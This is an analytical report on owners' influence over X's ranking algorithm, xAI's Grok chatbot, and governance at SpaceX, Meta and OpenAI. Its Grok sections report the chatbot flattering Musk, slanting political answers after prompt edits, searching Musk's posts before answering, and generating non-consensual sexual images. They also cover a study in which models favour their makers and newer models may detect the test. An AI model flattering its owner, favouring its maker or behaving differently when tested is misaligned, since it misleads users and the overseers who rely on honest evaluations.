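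Random assignment makes this the best evidence that X's ranking affects political opinion. But the experiment compared ranking with no ranking, not Musk's version with his predecessors', and it ended almost a year before he endorsed Trump. It is therefore better evidence of the power that comes with control of the algorithm than of how Musk used it. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment, in which researchers changed how people felt about the opposing party by moving posts hostile to it up or down in their X feeds. An owner could move posts in the same way by changing the algorithm's settings.

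### What the published code leaves out

X has published much of its code, but not enough to trace every decision behind a timeline. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the version released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. The audit worked backward from the finished timeline to find the part of the system that made each decision. In 13 places it could go no further because X had withheld a model, list, service or setting that the live system needs.

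The most important omission is the ranking weights. For each post, the system predicts the chance that a user will like it, reply to it or react in some other way. It multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. A document released in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying, and a like has a weight of 1, these two reactions contribute

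(1 × 0.10) + (27 × 0.02) = 0.64.

Reducing a reply's weight to 1 would lower the total to 0.12. Changing one weight can therefore determine whether posts that start arguments rank high or low. The 2025 release lists 30 such weights, all set to zero, and X supplies the real values from elsewhere.

Amnesty International (2025) concluded from the published code that X's design played a central role in spreading false stories that fuelled the racist riots in Britain in 2024. The code supports the concern that X rewarded heated exchanges, but without the real settings, it cannot show how much difference the design made.

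Paid verification shows up more clearly in X's code, which in 2023 multiplied the scores of blue-check subscribers' posts by four for users who followed them and by two for those who did not. But Efstratiou and colleagues found no significant gain in reach for subscribers in February 2023. X may have added the boost later, or other parts of the system may have offset it. By 2025 X no longer applied the explicit multipliers, but its ranking model still received each author's verification status. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how much the model used it.

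Grok can also label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is a statistic that does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

### How much to credit to Musk

The extra reach for paying subscribers is the change most safely attributed to Musk's ownership, because the company began selling the check mark under him and its code then tied ranking to the purchase. Musk's prominence in the ranked feed in February 2023 is also consistent with reports that he had ordered a boost, but the feed data alone cannot prove that he did.

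Musk's responsibility for the rise in hate speech is harder to measure. Users who became more abusive because they expected him to allow it were reacting to him, but not to anything he had yet done as owner. He had set the goal of reducing fake accounts himself, and the available measurements show no progress, so that failure is easier to judge.

We cannot tell whether the feed's lean to the right grew after the purchase. Huszár and colleagues measured posts by politicians and news outlets, while later researchers classified all kinds of political posts or their authors, so comparing their percentages would be misleading. Even if Musk only inherited the lean, he alone could decide whether to keep it. The old management had at least let its own researchers test the algorithm on millions of users and publish an embarrassing result.

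To settle what happened in July 2024, investigators would need a dated record of changes to the ranking system, the weights in use at the time and the results of X's internal tests. Messages between Musk and his engineers might show whether he asked for a change. Resolving the dispute over hate speech would require view counts from before and after the purchase, and the definition of hate speech the company used.

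## What Grok's behaviour shows about an owner's influence on a chatbot

The owner of a chatbot can influence the answers it gives, whereas the owner of a ranking algorithm chooses among posts that other people wrote. Grok, which replies to questions on X and in its own app, is made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and merged into SpaceX in 2026. xAI promotes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". In 2025, however, Grok at various times shielded Musk from criticism, repeated a theory he had promoted, looked up his opinions before answering and praised Hitler. xAI explained each as a mistake.

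### Where an owner can steer a chatbot

A language model first learns patterns from a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers. When a user asks a question, the software puts the system prompt before the question and may add web pages or posts from a search. The company also decides which features to release and with what filters.

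| Point of control | What an owner could change | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The texts the model learns from | Very little, unless the company describes them |
| Fine-tuning | The kinds of answer that training rewards | Only the effect on answers |
| System prompt | Instructions on tone, opinions and sources | The text, if the company publishes it |
| Search sources | The sites and accounts the software consults | Some searches and links, if the app displays them |
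| Release decisions | Features, filters and who gets access | The product, but not who approved it |

The system prompt is the quickest and easiest of these to change, and xAI has published Grok's since May 2025. But a published prompt does not reveal everything that shapes a chatbot's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X. xAI said the prompt had not changed. Fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output could explain the difference. xAI's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such methods too.

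### The incidents of 2025

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

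On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on other subjects, including a picture of a dog and a baseball player's record. Musk had repeatedly promoted this far-right conspiracy theory. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The company did not name the person, according to Neowin.

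Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person who made the change had bypassed xAI's existing review of prompt changes. xAI promised to review changes more strictly, have a team monitor answers around the clock, and publish its prompts so that outsiders could comment on every change.

The July incident began in June, when a user objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and, as Fortune (2025) reported, to assume that some media information was biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks.

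xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions and observed the effect. They identified three lines, which Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of a user's post, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, these made Grok echo the hateful opinions already present in a thread.

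This explanation is specific and plausible, but it leaves out xAI's wider aim. The old instruction about offending people encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the one xAI had just added deliberately after Musk's complaint. On 12 July, Maginative reported, Musk posted that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem himself through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In other words, he thought the underlying model's training limited what a prompt could do.

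xAI released Grok 4 the same week, and users soon noticed it searching for Musk's opinions. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before answering "Israel", according to Gizmodo. Howard found that less sensitive topics did not trigger the search.

Willison got the same result on the first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). Grok 4's displayed reasoning included a search of Musk's posts "to see if they guide the answer". But when Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok 4 wrote a long comparison of both sides. For another user, Grok 4 looked for Grok's own past statements and answered "Palestine".

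Grok 4 gave Willison its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool on request, and he found no instruction in either to consult Musk. He guessed that the model looked up Musk's views because it had connected being built by xAI with Musk's ownership of xAI. On 15 July, xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model, when asked for an opinion, reasoned that an AI has none and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison records that xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

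Users found a cruder bias in November, when Grok rated Musk fitter overall than LeBron James and ranked him among the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to produce absurd answers. Some of the questions were clearly designed that way, but that does not explain why the absurd answers were so consistently flattering to him.

### Sexualised images

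The next scandal concerned Grok's image-editing feature. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The women had not consented, and some of the people pictured were children. Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to a 24-hour count in early January. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

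It is unclear who approved the feature or chose to keep it running. On 2 January, Musk posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini, which suggests he had noticed the trend. A week later, the company limited image posting by Grok's account on X to requests from paying users, although others could still make images elsewhere on X and in the Grok app. On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. Later that day, xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing, but some users still could.

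By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened another on the day of xAI's announcement. The Philippines blocked Grok two days later. Malaysia and the Philippines each restored access within two weeks of blocking it, after the company announced or promised new safeguards. The timing of the first government actions suggests that outside pressure led the company to impose the restrictions, though it might already have been preparing them.

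The problem continued after the restrictions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. The same month, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken the country's privacy law. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in photographs took effect in December, while the European Commission was still investigating Grok under existing law.

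### How prompt changes moved political answers

People share a chatbot's strangest replies, so screenshots of them cannot show how it usually answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more systematic test that *The New York Times* ran in 2025. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

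Under the May prompt, Grok did not choose a side when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and its answer cited a lack of neutral statistics. Under the 6 July prompt, it named the left. By 11 July, xAI's changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the *Times*, quoted by FlowingData (2025).

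Asking the same questions under different prompts is a good way to isolate the prompt's effect. It doesn't measure the effect of changes xAI made through training, and 41 questions cannot cover all of politics. But the reporters also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's prompt, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The prompt therefore accounted for much of the slant in the public version.

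Some changes closely followed a request from Musk. Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns, as New England Public Media (2025) reported.

Musk defends Grok by saying that other companies' chatbots lean left and that Grok corrects for this. Early versions of Grok did give progressive answers on several subjects. xAI has also been open about the result it wants. In early 2026, Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land, and xAI called it the only "non-woke" model, according to Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Users who know this can choose another chatbot, but the promotion is hard to reconcile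 with a promise of neutrality, because a flat "no" to a disputed question is also a political position.

### Do chatbots favour their makers?

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies, using a method they had registered in advance. They asked the models 25 kinds of question about 206 negative news stories involving the companies. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

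A raw comparison would be unfair, because some stories are worse than others and some models are kinder to everyone. Finke and Casper adjusted for both. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, xAI's models average 0.55 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on other stories, while other companies' models average 0.40 and 0.50 on the same two groups. The partiality of xAI's models is then

(0.55 − 0.50) − (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.15.

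That is close to the actual result for xAI, the highest of the seven.

| Company | Estimated partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

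Grok 4.3 gave one of the most biased answers when asked how a user should treat xAI in light of Grok's searches for Musk's views. It recommended no change and praised the company's openness and quick response.

The ranking does not closely match founder control. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company, yet those companies' models showed no detectable partiality, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's did. Seven companies are too few to establish a pattern either way. The study measured loyalty to a company, which may differ from loyalty to its owner's politics.

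Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes of the bias: a company may want it, a company may produce it by accident (for example, by training on its employees' writing), or a model may develop it without being trained to. At the four companies with a measurable bias, the newest models had the least. The bias may really have fallen, or the newer models may have detected the test and answered more carefully.

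Results also depend on the task, and OpenAI's models can favour the company when discussing bad news about it without favouring it in forecasts. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, by 2035, and varied which company was tagged in the post they were assessing. Two OpenAI models gave the same estimate whether or not the post tagged OpenAI, but Gemini's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

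### Order, anticipation, accident or inference

Musk's direct influence is the best explanation for Grok's move to the right in July 2025. He complained in public, promised changes and said he had worked on the prompt himself, and the *Times* test shows that prompt changes moved the answers. There is no comparable evidence that he ordered the February or May changes. xAI denied that he was involved in the February change, but in its statement about the May change it did not say who had acted or why.

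If Babuschkin's account of February is right, an employee tried to please or protect the owner without being ordered to. That would still be owner influence, because staff at a company with one dominant person can learn what he wants from his posts and have little reason to expect trouble for guessing correctly. An order and a guess would leave the same line in the prompt, so investigators would need the messages that came before the change to tell which it was.

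Weak change control explains how these edits reached users. One employee acted alone in February, someone got around the review in May, and an update restored old instructions in July. It does not explain why the first two edits matched Musk's interests or opinions. The match could be a coincidence, especially since journalists look harder for changes that favour him. A full log of unapproved edits would help test this, because careless mistakes should not consistently favour him. Requiring a second person to approve prompt changes could have stopped the February edit, but it would do little against an edit that Musk wanted if he could dismiss the person who refused.

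Of Grok's behaviours, the searches for Musk's posts are the most likely to have come from the model's own inference. xAI's explanation fits Grok 4's displayed reasoning, the effect of replacing "you" with "one", and the lack of any visible instruction to search for his posts. Fine-tuning could also have rewarded agreement with Musk, and this would not necessarily show in the prompt or the displayed reasoning.

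Outsiders could test this without xAI's records. They could run the same model without xAI's prompt, tell it in some trials that xAI built it and in others that another company did, and count how often it looked up Musk. If it did so mainly when told that xAI built it, it was probably inferring whose views mattered. If it did so about equally often in both cases, training would be the more likely cause, although training may also have taught the model that xAI built it.

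## Meta and SpaceX: companies where one shareholder can outvote all others

Elon Musk at SpaceX, which now owns Grok and X, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can each outvote all their company's other shareholders combined. SpaceX had to describe Musk's powers in a public filing before it could list its shares. Its charter goes further than Meta's by taking away the board's power to dismiss the chief executive.

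### The June 2026 listing

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each (SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026)). The sale raised $75 billion, a record for an American stock market debut, and valued the company at $1.77 trillion (The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026)). Trading began on 12 June, and the shares closed that day at $160.95 (Space Foundation, 2026). SpaceX later announced that the banks running the sale had also used their full option to buy another 83 million shares, which brought the total raised to about $86 billion.

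SpaceX planned to spend the money on computing for AI, rockets and satellites. The buyers accepted unusually weak rights, which the company had disclosed in detail.

### Votes, directors and dismissal at SpaceX

SpaceX sold the public Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and the company may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, projected that Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the offering. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his equity at about 42%.

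Musk can vote some SpaceX shares that he has not yet earned. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the board granted him about 1.3 billion Class B shares in early 2026 that become fully his only if the company meets certain targets. For 1 billion of them, SpaceX must reach a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on data centres in space. All of these shares can be voted now, and they carry about a fifth of the company's votes. Musk would have a large majority without them, but they would become important if he sold his other shares.

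SpaceX's Class B holders also vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the board's eight seats. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk can decide those too because he holds a majority of the total vote.

The separate election would protect Musk's control even if he sold most of his stock. Class B shares lose their extra votes when an outsider buys them, so each sale reduces the number of shares that elect the five directors. On 1 May 2026, people other than Musk held about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk could outvote them by keeping slightly more than 384 million of his own, about 3% of all SpaceX shares after the offering.

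Musk's unearned shares alone would let him choose five of SpaceX's eight directors. If he sold every share he fully owned, he would fall to about 46% of the total vote but keep that power as long as he stayed employed and the awards remained outstanding. He has agreed not to sell for 366 days after the offering, but the voting rules continue after that.

SpaceX's directors lack a board's usual power to dismiss the chief executive. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chair or chief executive. Before the listing, investors warned that he could lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026). If Musk fell seriously ill and refused to step aside, the other seven directors could not replace him, even if they all agreed that he had to go.

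SpaceX's board considers five of its members independent under Nasdaq's rules. One of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, is also a director of Tesla, and another, Steve Jurvetson, was one until 2020. Nasdaq's test allows these ties, which do not prove that either man would defer to Musk. SpaceX also uses the controlled-company exemption to put Antonio Gracias, a director it does not count as independent, on the committee for pay and board nominations.

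### Opportunities and contracts

Directors must usually offer their company a business opportunity that belongs to it before taking the opportunity for themselves. SpaceX's charter gives up most of that protection. The company keeps its claim only if an opportunity reaches a director or officer "expressly and solely" through their role or shareholding at SpaceX.

If a supplier offered Musk, who runs both Tesla and SpaceX, a large batch of scarce AI chips, he could send them to Tesla or start another company to buy them, and SpaceX's shareholders would have no claim to the lost profit. The exception is an offer clearly made to him only in his role at SpaceX. Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (June 2026), object that the clause lets Musk take any opportunity presented to SpaceX. The exception makes that slightly too strong, but few offers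 to a person with so many companies will concern only one of them.

Musk's companies already do a lot of business with one another. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025 and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026. xAI has also committed to pay $20.2 billion over the lifetimes of three leases for computing equipment from Valor, Gracias's investment firm. SpaceX guarantees the leases.

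The leases may well be fair, since AI companies badly needed equipment and few lenders could provide so much of it. Outside shareholders still need to know who checked the terms. xAI signed the leases before SpaceX had a written policy for its audit committee to review insiders' deals, which SpaceX planned to adopt only when it listed. The committee would start with two members, because exchange rules allow a newly listed company up to a year to appoint the third.

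### What Texas law adds

SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024. Texas corporate law gives the company and its directors several protections that Delaware law does not, and SpaceX adopted other protections in its bylaws.

| What a shareholder might do | What SpaceX requires |
|---|---|
| Submit a proposal for a vote | Hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and canvass holders of at least 67% of the votes |
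| Sue on the company's behalf | Hold 3% of the shares, alone or with others |
| Hold a director or officer liable | Prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law |
| Sue as a group | Get the company's agreement to combine the claims |
| Ask for a jury | Not available, because buying a share waives the right |

A 3% stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price, an amount few investors could hold in one company. The canvassing rule requires a shareholder to ask holders of 67% of the votes for support. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so a shareholder cannot meet this requirement without asking Musk.

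Some of these limits protect companies from weak lawsuits, which lawyers can bring for someone with a handful of shares and then settle for a fee, while the other shareholders gain almost nothing. But the investor who challenged Musk's Tesla pay package owned only nine shares, and that case led to a full trial. A minimum shareholding of $53 billion blocks serious claims as well as frivolous ones.

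The standard for liability probably matters more than the minimum stake needed to sue. In Delaware, a court may examine whether a controller's deal was fair if neither disinterested directors nor disinterested shareholders approved it. In Texas, a SpaceX shareholder who met the minimum would have to prove something closer to deliberate wrongdoing, even if the price was poor. SpaceX warned investors that courts had not yet tested some of its rules, including the one that sends claims under federal securities law to a Texas state court.

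### How X and xAI became part of SpaceX

xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. In its accounts, SpaceX treats the mergers as transactions between entities under common control. Under American accounting rules, a buyer in such a deal carries over the seller's existing book values and restates past results as though the companies had already been together. The accounts therefore provide no fresh estimate of what X or xAI was worth.

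According to press reports, the second deal valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. At those prices, xAI's owners would receive 20% of the combined company. If xAI was worth only $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion and their 20% would be worth $230 billion, $80 billion more than they contributed. SpaceX's previous owners would lose the same $80 billion.

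The effect on Musk would depend on his stake in each company. If he owned equal percentages of both, his gain on xAI would equal his loss on SpaceX. If he owned a larger percentage of xAI than of SpaceX, he would profit from a high price for xAI. An investor who owned 1% of SpaceX and none of xAI would lose $800 million whatever Musk's stakes were. If the deal had undervalued xAI, xAI's outside investors would have lost instead.

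Rival bidders, independent directors, shareholders and the stock market can usually test such a price. A rival bidder can offer more, but Musk could refuse to sell to anyone else. Independent directors can hire their own advisers and reject the terms, but the protection they provide depends on their independence, and Gracias's firm had money at stake in its leases to xAI. A binding vote by shareholders who owned stock in only one of the companies would have been a stronger test. The stock market could not test the price before June 2026 because neither company had listed shares, and since then it has priced the whole group, not xAI alone.

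The merger also changed who pays for Grok. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, while its satellite internet business earned $4.4 billion. When xAI was a separate company, it had to persuade investors to cover its losses, but Musk can now cover them with money from satellite customers and SpaceX's shareholders. SpaceX can raise $75 billion in a day, so an advertising boycott like the one at Twitter is a much smaller threat to it.

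### Whether investors should worry

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that investors who admire Musk may trust him to increase SpaceX's total value, but that this gives them no reason to trust how he will divide it. He could get a larger share through favourable contracts, asset sales or pay awards. This objection applies even if Musk is as talented as his supporters believe. That, together with the charter's clause on opportunities and Texas's demanding standard for liability, makes it their strongest.

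Bebchuk and Kastiel also doubt that anyone can predict Musk's judgement decades ahead. He was 54 when SpaceX listed, and his powers have no expiry date. Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to his family or to certain trusts, so his heirs or trustees could inherit control. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that SpaceX did not disclose who those people would be. Investors therefore cannot study a successor's record before buying shares, as they can Musk's.

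Another objection is that Musk could later sell stock, which would leave him with less to lose from a bad decision. Critics also worry that he will give SpaceX too little attention. The company commits to keeping him as chief executive and chair, but he doesn't commit to working any set number of hours there. While running Tesla, he spent months on the Twitter purchase and later on DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

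Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) defend dual-class shares in general in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*. They argue that critics misuse the classic work on the separation of ownership and control. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means worried about companies with thousands of small shareholders, where nobody had enough votes to stop a hired manager with no stock from doing as he liked. A dominant shareholder has enough votes and can discipline management.

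That argument answers a particular problem well, and Musk's 42% stake gives it some force. But Musk also manages SpaceX, and nobody can supervise him as he can supervise the other executives. The argument would also weaken if he sold much of his stake, because SpaceX would then resemble the company Berle and Means feared, run by a manager with little stock whom the owners could not remove.

Sonnenfeld and Tian also point to Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway, Michael Dell, and Google's founders as revered builders with similar structures. These examples show that founders with extra votes can be very successful, but not how often founders with the same protection fail. Buffett is also an imperfect comparison because he held well under half of Berkshire's votes. SpaceX's share price rose on its first day of trading, but this is weak evidence for either side. Investors may have liked Musk's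 freedom, or disliked it and bought anyway because no other company offered the same rockets and satellites.

### Meta's new nonvoting stock

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes (Gioino, 2026). On paper, his board is much more independent than Musk's. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* counts 11 of the 12 director nominees as independent, although Zuckerberg's votes elect them.

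| | SpaceX | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's equity | About 42% | About 13% |
| Founder's votes | 82.4% expected at listing | About 61% |
| Independent directors | 5 of 8 | 11 of 12 nominees |
| Who can dismiss the founder as chief executive | Holders of Class B shares | The board |
| State of incorporation | Texas | Delaware |

In October 2026, Meta announced a new Class C stock with no votes. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, says they will receive one Class C share for each share they own. The company can later issue more to raise money, pay employees or buy other businesses. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) says Meta could also use the shares to recruit star AI researchers.

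Issuing one-vote shares would gradually reduce Zuckerberg's voting power. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, puts his share of the vote at 60.6%. Meta would have to issue roughly 1.2 billion one-vote shares, adding about 21% to the present total of votes, to bring his share down to half. Issuing Class C shares, which carry no votes, would reduce his percentage of the equity but not his share of the vote.

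Meta could have raised about $700 billion in voting stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). That is a large sum even for a company that expects to need hundreds of billions of dollars for AI. The plan gives Meta more freedom in the long run, but its immediate need for money doesn't explain why the new stock had to be nonvoting.

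Zuckerberg also had a personal reason to want Class C shares. California voters were considering a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, which might have cost him $12 billion, and he told Meta's directors that he might leave the state. Selling Class C shares would let him raise the money without giving up votes. But if he had sold enough ten-vote shares to pay the tax, he would still have held roughly 59% of the vote, so the tax alone did not threaten his control either. Voters rejected the tax in November, but the stock plan remained.

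Under the agreement, Zuckerberg can initially sell up to a fifth of his new Class C shares. If a Class C share is worth as much as a Class A share, selling that fifth would reduce his equity from 13% to 11.7% without changing his votes. Selling all of them would reduce it to 6.5%, and under the agency-cost formula he would then tolerate larger losses to the company for the same private benefit. However, Meta restricts when he can sell the rest and ties further Class C dividends to very ambitious share-price targets. The board also treats his existing stake as a reason not to pay him in cash or stock, which saves the other shareholders money.

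A committee of disinterested directors negotiated the plan and unanimously recommended it. The committee asked for terms that would eventually end Zuckerberg's special voting control, and he refused (Libbey, 2026, *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*). The directors could have rejected the plan, but instead they got limits on his share sales and left his voting control unchanged.

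Seven entities that hold Zuckerberg's shares then approved the plan in writing on 20 October. Together they had 56.1% of the vote, so Meta did not need a shareholder meeting, and it told other investors only after the decision. Facebook had proposed much the same plan in 2016, and holders of more than 70% of the disinterested shares voted against it. Zuckerberg's votes were enough to pass it, but shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, five days before the trial.

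Shareholders have sued again, with union pension funds and other investors bringing a case in Delaware against Zuckerberg and the directors, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports their allegation that he "has always been fixated with his control." The new charter is due to take effect on 19 January 2027. The trial will follow in April, according to *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026).

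The shareholders face a harder task than they did in 2017, because under Delaware's 2025 amendments a committee's approval can be enough to protect such a deal. The case may depend on whether these directors were disinterested and did their work properly, rather than on whether most other investors wanted the plan.

### Three decisions at Meta

Zuckerberg benefits from his control over share sales, but the public is more likely to notice his decisions about products. In 2019, Meta temporarily banned Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and several executives wanted to make the ban permanent because they feared harm to girls. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, Massachusetts alleged that Zuckerberg rejected the proposal in 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. One executive recorded her disagreement but accepted his decision.

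Meta replied that it does ban filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery. The evidence of harm was also less certain than the executives' concern might suggest, and a chief executive without extra votes could have made the same choice. According to the state, though, Zuckerberg made the final decision. The directors had no part in it, as is usual for a single feature. Meta (2026) told investors that its board remained focused on overseeing youth safety, but general oversight does not give executives a way to appeal such a decision.

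Meta later agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion over ten years to settle litigation about social media and teenagers' mental health, as Libbey notes. The litigation covered far more than filters. If Meta pays the full amount, Zuckerberg would bear about $2.4 billion of it through his present stake, and other shareholders would bear the remaining $16 billion.

Spending on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's plan for shared virtual worlds, is a better test of whether a board will restrain a founder, because directors do review large budgets. Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and related software, had an operating loss of $10.2 billion in 2021. In October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter asked Meta to limit its metaverse investment to $5 billion a year. The division's operating loss still rose to $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024.

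The board could have imposed a limit like Altimeter's but let the spending grow. Its directors may have agreed with Zuckerberg. Meta could afford the losses, and its smart glasses later found buyers, so a patient board might have continued without pressure from a controlling shareholder. Investors who disagreed could sell their shares or complain, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg. They still could not in October 2025, when their alarm over AI spending erased $214 billion of Meta's market value. That figure comes from PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by a network of institutional investors.

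In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful content. He argued that the company had been removing too much legitimate speech. Meta's Oversight Board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily and departing from its usual procedure. It also found no public information about whether Meta had first examined the risks to human rights.

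Besides founder control, political pressure could explain Meta's new moderation rules. Donald Trump had attacked the company's moderation for years and was about to return to the presidency, and a company with no controlling shareholder might also have wanted to please him. But a chief executive without voting control would have needed the directors' continued support for such a public reversal. Meta had announced three new directors the day before, including Dana White, a longtime Trump ally who runs the mixed martial arts company UFC. There is little public evidence that the directors shaped the new rules or tried to delay them.

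## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies designed to divide control

No single person can outvote everyone else at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation chooses the directors. At Anthropic, seven founders share a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote, and a trust whose members own no stock chooses most of the board. Both boards can, at least on paper, dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board did so in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

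### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. In November 2023 the board had six members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, held two of the seats, so the other four members could outvote them.

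On 17 November those four directors dismissed Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no example. It did not need anyone's approval to dismiss him, but it had not won the support of OpenAI's employees or investors.

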